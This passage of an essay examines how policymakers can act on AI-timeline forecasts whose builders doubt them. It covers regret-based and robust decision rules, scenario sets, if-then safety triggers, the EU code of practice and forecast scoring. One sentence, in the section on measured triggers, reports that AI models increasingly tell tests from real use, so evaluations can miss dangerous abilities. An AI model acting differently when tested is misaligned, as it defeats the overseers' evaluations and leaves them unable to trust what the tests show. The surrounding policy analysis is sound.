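Adjustments worked best when a planner or an economist had specific information that the model left out. AI forecasters sometimes have such information, as when Lifland adjusts for AI's effect on chip production. His adjustment for unknown mistakes is weaker because it isn't based on anything specific. He has cited such mistakes, along with data shortages, in more than one round of forecasts. By Bernanke's standard, a correction made repeatedly for the same reason belongs in the model's equations, so at least the one for data shortages should be there.

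A model fitted to the past is least reliable when the world changes, and the Bank's staff beat their models by a wide margin on GDP during the pandemic. But the staff could see the lockdowns happening, whereas nobody can yet observe an economy run mostly by AI. The advantage of the Bank's judgment had also largely disappeared for forecasts two years ahead, even though its economists forecast those quantities every quarter. Adjustments to AI timelines often concern events five or more years away.

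The AI Futures Project does keep a record of its adjustments, but the record is still too short to show whether they help. If a forecaster's adjustments help 60% of the time, it takes about 150 independent ones to have a good chance of telling that apart from coin flips. Fildes and colleagues had 60,000 forecasts. The Bank's evaluation covered 43 quarterly rounds, but its three-year forecasts overlap so much that they amount to far fewer independent tests. The AI Futures forecasters have published about ten adjustments and, as of August, were still waiting for the first outcome. The IPCC's 2013 downgrade will take even longer to check, because it concerns temperatures at the end of this century.

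Forecasters could get feedback sooner by publishing raw and adjusted predictions for things they can measure within a year, such as AI companies' revenue or how long a task the best system can complete. Ten forecasters who each made five such predictions a year would produce 150 in three years, although predictions affected by the same surprises would provide less evidence than 150 independent ones. A good score would mostly show that a forecaster understands present-day AI, and the Bank's experience suggests that such knowledge helps little with predictions further ahead. A bad score would be more informative, because if forecasters' adjustments make their one-year predictions worse, readers have a reason to use the raw model for 2032.

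## How policymakers can act on models their builders doubt

Officials have to decide before anyone can check how accurate these forecasts are. In December 2025, someone planning for the Automated Coder could use the late 2030 date from Lifland's model or Lifland's own estimate of mid-2032, and each choice had a serious fault.

Anyone can reproduce a date from the model, but the date looks far more exact than the knowledge behind it. Similarly, a finance ministry that budgeted for GATE's 23% growth would be relying on one poorly measured parameter and a hypothetical planner. In *Policy analysis with incredible certitude* (2011), the economist Charles Manski criticized analysts for regularly predicting the effects of policies with more confidence than their assumptions support. The habits he listed include wishful extrapolation and "duelling certitudes", in which rival analysts make contradictory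 predictions and each presents theirs as exact. In *The lure of incredible certitude* (2019), Manski points out that weaker assumptions usually give a range instead of a single number, and that many researchers still prefer the single number. GATE's builders, for instance, could publish the growth rates for every value of ρ they allow. The range would be awkward to budget with, but it would show ministers how much the growth rate depends on ρ.

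Following the builder's judgment avoids some known errors, since Lifland knows what his model leaves out. But an official can't examine his reasoning the way she can examine equations. If she learns that training data will be plentiful, she can't tell how much to subtract from mid-2032 unless he has said how much of the delay he attributed to data. She also has to choose which builder to follow, and that choice largely settles the date. Kokotajlo and Lifland shared a model, yet their own medians that month were about two and a half years apart. An agency that has already decided what to do can pick the builder whose date supports its decision.

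### An example with numbers

Often the official doesn't need a date. Suppose, with invented numbers, that preparing for a fast AI transition costs a government $1 billion, and that a fast transition then costs it another $5 billion if it has prepared and $20 billion if it hasn't. *Regret* is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice would have, given what happened.

| Choice | Cost if the transition is fast | Cost if it isn't | Regret if fast | Regret if not |
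|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Don't prepare | 20 | 0 | 14 | 0 |

If p is the probability of a fast transition, the expected cost is 1 + 5p with preparation and 20p without it. The two are equal when 15p = 1, so preparation has the lower expected cost if p is above 1 in 15, or about 6.7%.

| Probability of a fast transition | Expected cost, prepared | Expected cost, unprepared |
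|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 5% | 1.25 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 10 |

If preparing costs 1 unit of money and saves 15 when the event happens, the government should prepare whenever the probability is above about 7%. Forecasters who say 10% and 50% would then agree on preparing, while forecasters who say 2% and 10% would disagree, even though their estimates are much closer. Even in the second case, the wrong choice wastes little money. Failing to prepare wastes 0.5 units on average if 10% is right, and preparing wastes 0.7 if 2% is right, so a study to settle the question is worth at most 0.7.

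The wider dispute matters again if the government can do more than the basic program. If a larger program costs 2 and cuts the damage to 1, it beats the basic program when p is above 25%, so the forecaster who puts p at 50% wants it and the one who puts p at 10% doesn't. If the larger program builds on the basic one, the government can start the basic one while the forecasters argue.

### Rules that need no agreed forecast

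When nobody can agree on p, a government can choose the option with the *least maximum regret*, which it can calculate without p. Its maximum regret is 1 if it prepares and 14 if it doesn't, so it prepares.

*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to 100 climate-economy models assembled from published parts. It finds the best policy for each model, then tests all 100 policies in every model. The policy with the smallest maximum regret cuts net carbon dioxide emissions to zero by 2050. The policy that maximizes the average result, with all models weighted equally, reaches net zero almost thirty years later.

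The gap exists because emitting 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much causes about four times as much regret, on average, as emitting 500 billion tonnes too little, and fifteen times as much in the worst case. Choosing by average regret instead of maximum regret gives nearly the same policy until 2050, so the result doesn't depend only on the worst case. The result also depends on which models are included, because the largest regrets come from models in which warming slows economic growth for years, an effect economists still dispute.

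The rule's recommendation also depends on which options are on the list, sometimes absurdly. Suppose somebody offers the government in the example a bet that earns 20 if there is no fast transition and costs 40 if there is. The bet is the worst option by this rule, with a maximum regret of 34. But it raises the best possible result in the slow world, so the maximum regret becomes 21 for preparing and 20 for not preparing. The rule now recommends not preparing, even though the government should refuse the bet.

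A stricter rule, called *max-min*, ignores regret and picks the option with the best worst case. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes it as often too conservative. If preparation cost 13 instead of 1, the worst case would cost 18 with preparation and 20 without. A government using max-min would therefore prepare, while one using least maximum regret would not, because preparing would save only a net 2 in a fast transition and waste all 13 otherwise.

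The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted *robust control* from engineering for a person who has one model and suspects that it is slightly wrong. She imagines an opponent who can change the model's probabilities to hurt her but is penalized for every change, and she picks the action that does best against this opponent. In a problem with two outcomes, the opponent multiplies the odds of the bad one by e^(L/θ), where L is the extra loss it causes and θ sets the penalty. Suppose θ is 10 and the model gives the bad outcome a 5% probability, at which preparing for it is not quite worthwhile. The opponent raises the 5% to 28% against an unprepared government, which stands to lose 20, but only to 8% against a prepared one, which stands to lose 5. After the penalty, the total cost is 2.8 for the unprepared government and 1.3 for the prepared one, including the cost of preparing,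 so the government prepares. Hansen and Sargent suggest setting θ so that the opponent's version would be hard to tell from the original model with the data available. An economist with decades of quarterly figures can do this, but a modeler of a future AI economy has no such data, and her model may be far from the truth.

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND, a US research organization, start from a plan instead of a forecast. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes their method, *robust decision making*, as a way to improve decisions, not predictions. It is meant for *deep uncertainty*, which RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* defines as not knowing, or not agreeing on, the best model or the likelihood of future events. Analysts test a proposed plan in many simulated futures, look for what the failures have in common, revise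 the plan so that it fails in fewer futures, and test it again. In the example, preparation is worth its cost only if p times the damage it prevents is at least that cost. If it prevents 15, p has to exceed 6.7%, but if it prevents only 5, p has to exceed 20%. An official who believes p is around 10% would therefore learn more from testing whether the preparations work than from another timeline forecast.

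The philosophers Brian Hill, Richard Bradley and Joe Roussos have worked on rules that require more confidence when the stakes are higher. The decision maker writes down several ranges for p, each wider than the last, and says how confident she is in each. Suppose she thinks p is about 4%, is fairly confident that it lies between 2% and 10%, and is very confident that it lies between 0.5% and 40%. When the stakes are low, she can use the 4%. When they are high, she has to use the widest range and, if she is cautious, judge each option by its worst expected result within that range. At 40%, her expected loss is 8 if she does not prepare and 3 if she does, so she prepares. The IPCC already publishes findings in roughly the form this rule needs, with a range and a level of confidence, but most AI forecasters publish only the range.

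### When large stakes outweigh doubt

These rules make it easy to act on a model that nobody quite believes, which also makes them easy to abuse. If the two losses in the example are multiplied by a thousand, a fast transition causes a loss of 20,000 without preparation and 5,000 with it. Preparation is then worthwhile if p is above 1 in 15,000, so a reader who gives the story one chance in 10,000 has to act on it. Apparently, a modeler could make anyone act by presenting a large enough disaster, as the stranger does in Pascal's mugging.

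The newer rules handle doubted models worse than minimizing expected cost does. Minimizing maximum regret gives a disaster full weight, however unlikely it is. The confidence rule widens the range of p as the stakes rise, so it admits more speculative models when the predicted losses are largest.

Karnofsky's answer to Pascal's mugging, that a bolder claim needs better evidence, is right but may not be enough. When the stakes rise a thousandfold, the probability needed to justify action falls a thousandfold. For his answer to work, the claim's probability must fall just as fast, and nobody can show that it always does.

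Policymakers can better judge a tiny risk by asking what else might happen at similar odds. At one chance in 10,000, preparation prevents an expected loss of 1.5 at a cost of 1, a net gain of 0.5. But preparing could itself go wrong, for example if a government gained emergency powers and then abused them. A one in 20,000 chance that preparing causes a loss of 15,000 would subtract 0.75, turning the gain into a net loss of 0.25. At these odds the answer depends on guesses that nobody can check, so a tiny probability of a huge loss is a poor reason to do anything expensive.

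A government can also set conditions for using a model in the calculation. It could require a stated mechanism, inputs that other people can look up, and no reliance on an event that has already failed to happen. GATE's default run would fail the last condition, though a run with actual investment might pass. An official who dislikes a model's result will be tempted to apply the conditions more strictly.

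The Pascal's mugging objection is much weaker when the probabilities are ordinary. It does not apply to insuring a house against a 1% chance of fire, for example. The main forecasts of advanced AI put the chance of its arrival within the next ten years in the tens of percent, so the dispute is about how well preparation works and what it costs.

### Scenarios without probabilities

Several official bodies now publish sets of AI scenarios where they might once have published a forecast. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote four scenarios for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. These range from a plateau at about the level of late 2025 to AI that matches or surpasses people at cognitive work. The researchers assign no probabilities and advise policymakers to consider the whole range. The experts they interviewed mostly expected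 something in the middle, with progress slowing or continuing at its recent pace, but all of them thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for governments, includes the same scenarios. It describes an "evidence dilemma": a government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, and one that waits for proof may be unprotected when the harm comes. Its proposals include contingency plans for several scenarios at once and rules that still work if AI speeds up or slows down. It also cites a pilot study of whether AI could soon make as much progress in two years as it did in the six years to 2024. The median AI forecasting expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster (a generalist with an excellent forecasting record) gave it 8%. A government with the costs in the example wouldn't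 have to decide who was right, because both figures are above 6.7%.

A list of scenarios goes out of date, as a forecast does. According to the safety report, the best AI in 2025 could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about 2.5 hours, with a 50% success rate. *AI Scenarios 2030* (UK Government Office for Science, 2026) reports that METR's estimate was 12 hours by February 2026. AI did not stop at its 2025 level, although it could still stop at a higher one. Scenario writers who attach no probabilities have no standard way to show that a scenario has become less likely, so someone has to remove or rewrite it.

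The British scenarios, published in June, describe five futures, from a "Slow Burn" with limited adoption to a "Take-Off" in which AI outperforms experts at nearly everything. The Government Office for Science left out any action by the UK government, so that departments can add their own policies and see how they perform in each future. It also did not assess how likely each future is. Leaving out likelihoods is sensible for stress-testing one policy, but it doesn't help much with choosing between two policies when each does better in a different future.

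In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) tried to work out actions from possible futures. They object to what they call predict-then-act planning, in which a government ranks risks by likelihood and impact and prepares for those at the top. Pandemic influenza headed the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans didn't allow for people spreading a virus without symptoms, as happened with COVID-19. The UK's security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and any risk it considers rarer than once in 100,000 years. An unfamiliar AI risk can therefore be left out just because someone guessed that it was very unlikely.

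Instead, the team considered four kinds of threat: cyberattacks, biological attacks, loss of control over AI, and the concentration of power. For each, it looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations of three yes-or-no features, such as whether the harm was intended. This guards against a lopsided list like the one US emergency planners once used, in which 12 of the 15 scenarios were about terrorism, which skewed what they prepared for. The team then rated whether various government abilities, such as stopping a company from running a dangerous model, would help in each scenario and whether they might backfire.

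Most of the decision rules that Mengesha and colleagues tried ranked the abilities in nearly the same order. Mobilizing institutions quickly and acting jointly with other countries came near the top almost every time. The exception was a rule that counted only abilities able to stop a crisis outright. Under that rule, mobilizing institutions was useful in 4% of scenarios, and the ability to contain an AI system already in use came first, at 32%. If the agreement among the other rules held up, a government could start on the abilities they all rank highly before deciding how cautious to be. So far the agreement rests on 13 of the 65 abilities, each with at most two ratings, and the researchers say they treat the ranking as tentative.

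Frelinger and Mueller (2026) make a similar argument about national security in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to prioritize avoiding disaster on the way to advanced AI, whatever course the technology takes, and to keep its later options open.

### Rules triggered by measurements

A government can also act on a measurement instead of a predicted date. Under an *if-then commitment*, an AI company names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and promises specific safeguards if its tests find that ability. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

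The European Union has built this approach into its code of practice for *general-purpose AI*, meaning AI that can do many kinds of task. The European Commission published the code in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, contains the rules for the most advanced models. Companies that sign it define risk levels by abilities they can measure, including at least one level that their model hasn't reached. They may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable after adding a safety margin.

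Signatories to the code still use modeling to estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, and when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest level they have reached so far. They may give the date as a range or a probability distribution, but they have to justify it and state its assumptions. They may also describe the size of a risk with a single word, such as "moderate". Manski would presumably prefer a range, since two companies can mean very different things by "moderate" and neither can be proved wrong.

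The AI Act itself relies partly on a cruder measure, presuming that a model belongs in the most advanced group if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The experts who led work on the safety chapter warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed this threshold, though they had only 5 to 15 companies in mind. The threshold can also miss dangerous models. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the central estimate in the safety report, in four years a company could match one of today's 10^25 models with about an eightieth of the computation.

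Measured triggers also have weaknesses. Mengesha and colleagues note that companies set quite different thresholds and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm when a company has crossed one. According to the safety report, AI models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a test can miss a dangerous ability.

Setting a trigger also requires a forecast of how fast an ability will grow, though not of the date it will become dangerous. Suppose an ability doubles every five months and the safeguard takes 15 months to build. The ability will grow eightfold in that time, so the company has to start building when it measures an eighth of the dangerous level. If the doubling time turns out to be four months, it should have started at about a thirteenth. Forecasters disagree less about recent doubling times than about arrival dates, but a model of AI progress still affects the level at which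 the trigger is set.

### Planning for broad timelines

Most preparations take longer than 15 months, so people have to begin them before a trigger occurs. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord argues that planners should prepare for the full range of possible arrival dates for advanced AI instead of trying to decide whether it is near or far. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and that doubles the speed of scientific and technological progress. His median date for it is 2038, and his 80% range is 3 to 100 years away.

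Ord defends such a wide range by pointing out that well-informed experts disagree and that many of them have wide ranges too. He divides one of Kokotajlo's distributions among US presidential terms and gets 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for later. A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would be unready in about two cases out of three.

Ord warns ministers against two mistakes. One is to treat uncertainty as permission to believe whichever plausible date is most convenient, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as usual because experts also find it credible that it won't erupt. This mistake is easy to make when scenarios come without probabilities. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to clear, which probably won't happen until the change is already under way and only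 blunt measures remain.

Ord recommends that governments lean toward early dates, because the world is least prepared for them. He suspects the opposite problem among people who already work on AI risk, who may neglect projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field or writing a book. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value. Other considerations favor quick work, such as how few people do it now. He still guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to have an effect should stick with it about half the time.

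Expert disagreement is a weaker reason for a wide range than Ord suggests. If some forecasters build better models or have better records, their dates deserve more weight, and the range should narrow. There is little basis for ranking them yet, so Ord's advice is reasonable for now. The advice also requires less precision than a timeline model gives. In the example, his one-in-five estimate is three times the probability at which preparation becomes worthwhile, so it could be wrong by a factor of two without changing the decision.

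### What modelers should publish

Governments could use doubted models more easily if builders reported their doubts in a standard way. In 2020, while governments were relying heavily on pandemic models, Andrea Saltelli and colleagues published a manifesto in *Nature*, "Five ways to ensure that models serve society". They asked modelers to test their assumptions by varying all the uncertain inputs together, avoid adding detail for its own sake, be open about how their purposes and interests shape a model, remember that a number can create false confidence, and say plainly when they don't know. Varying the inputs one at a time, as Pindyck preferred, also takes little work once a model exists, and modelers can publish both tests.

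The manifesto doesn't cover how to report a modeler who expects something other than the model's result. Publishing the model output and the overall forecast side by side, with equal prominence, would prevent some of the confusion in press reports of AI timelines. The gap between them also needs an explanation that readers can take apart. Here is how a forecast of the Automated Coder might look, with invented adjustments:

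| Item | Median | Reason | Drop it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model output | Late 2030 | | |
| Shortage of training data | 9 months later | Model assumes enough data | Companies train leading systems mostly on generated data |
| Undiscovered mistakes | 12 months later | Past corrections moved dates later | Outside reviewers check the code and find no large errors |
| Automation of chip production | 3 months earlier | Model leaves it out | Chip output grows no faster than before |
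| Overall forecast | Mid-2032 | | |

A reader who doesn't expect a data shortage can delete that line from the list and get a date in autumn 2031. Without the list, she would have to accept or reject the whole year-and-a-half adjustment.

The last column copies an idea from the EU's code, which has companies state the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate their case for releasing a model. The code also has companies keep a dated log of every change to their safety framework and the reason for it. Forecasters could keep a similar log, so that readers can see whether an adjustment for "unknown mistakes" ever shrinks after someone fixes the mistakes.

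Somebody then has to score both numbers. For a yes-or-no event, the usual measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. In August 2026 Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, and Halstead himself gave 60%. If it arrives by then, the model scores 0.09 and Halstead 0.16; otherwise, the model scores 0.49 and Halstead 0.36. Average scores over many forecasts would show whether his adjustments help, but a single result would show little. The EU's code gives companies a reason to keep such records, because the safety margin must account for how accurate similar assessments were in the past.

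Conditional projections need a different test, because their conditions may never hold. The builder can rerun the model with what actually happened, as the Bank of England did with energy prices. Suppose GATE gives 4% growth for 2027 when someone enters the real AI investment of 2025 and 2026, and the world economy grows by 3%. Most of the error in the original 23% projection would then have come from the planner's spending. If the corrected run still gave 15%, the equations would be at fault, and the builders would have to revise the lessons they kept from the model as well as the growth figure.
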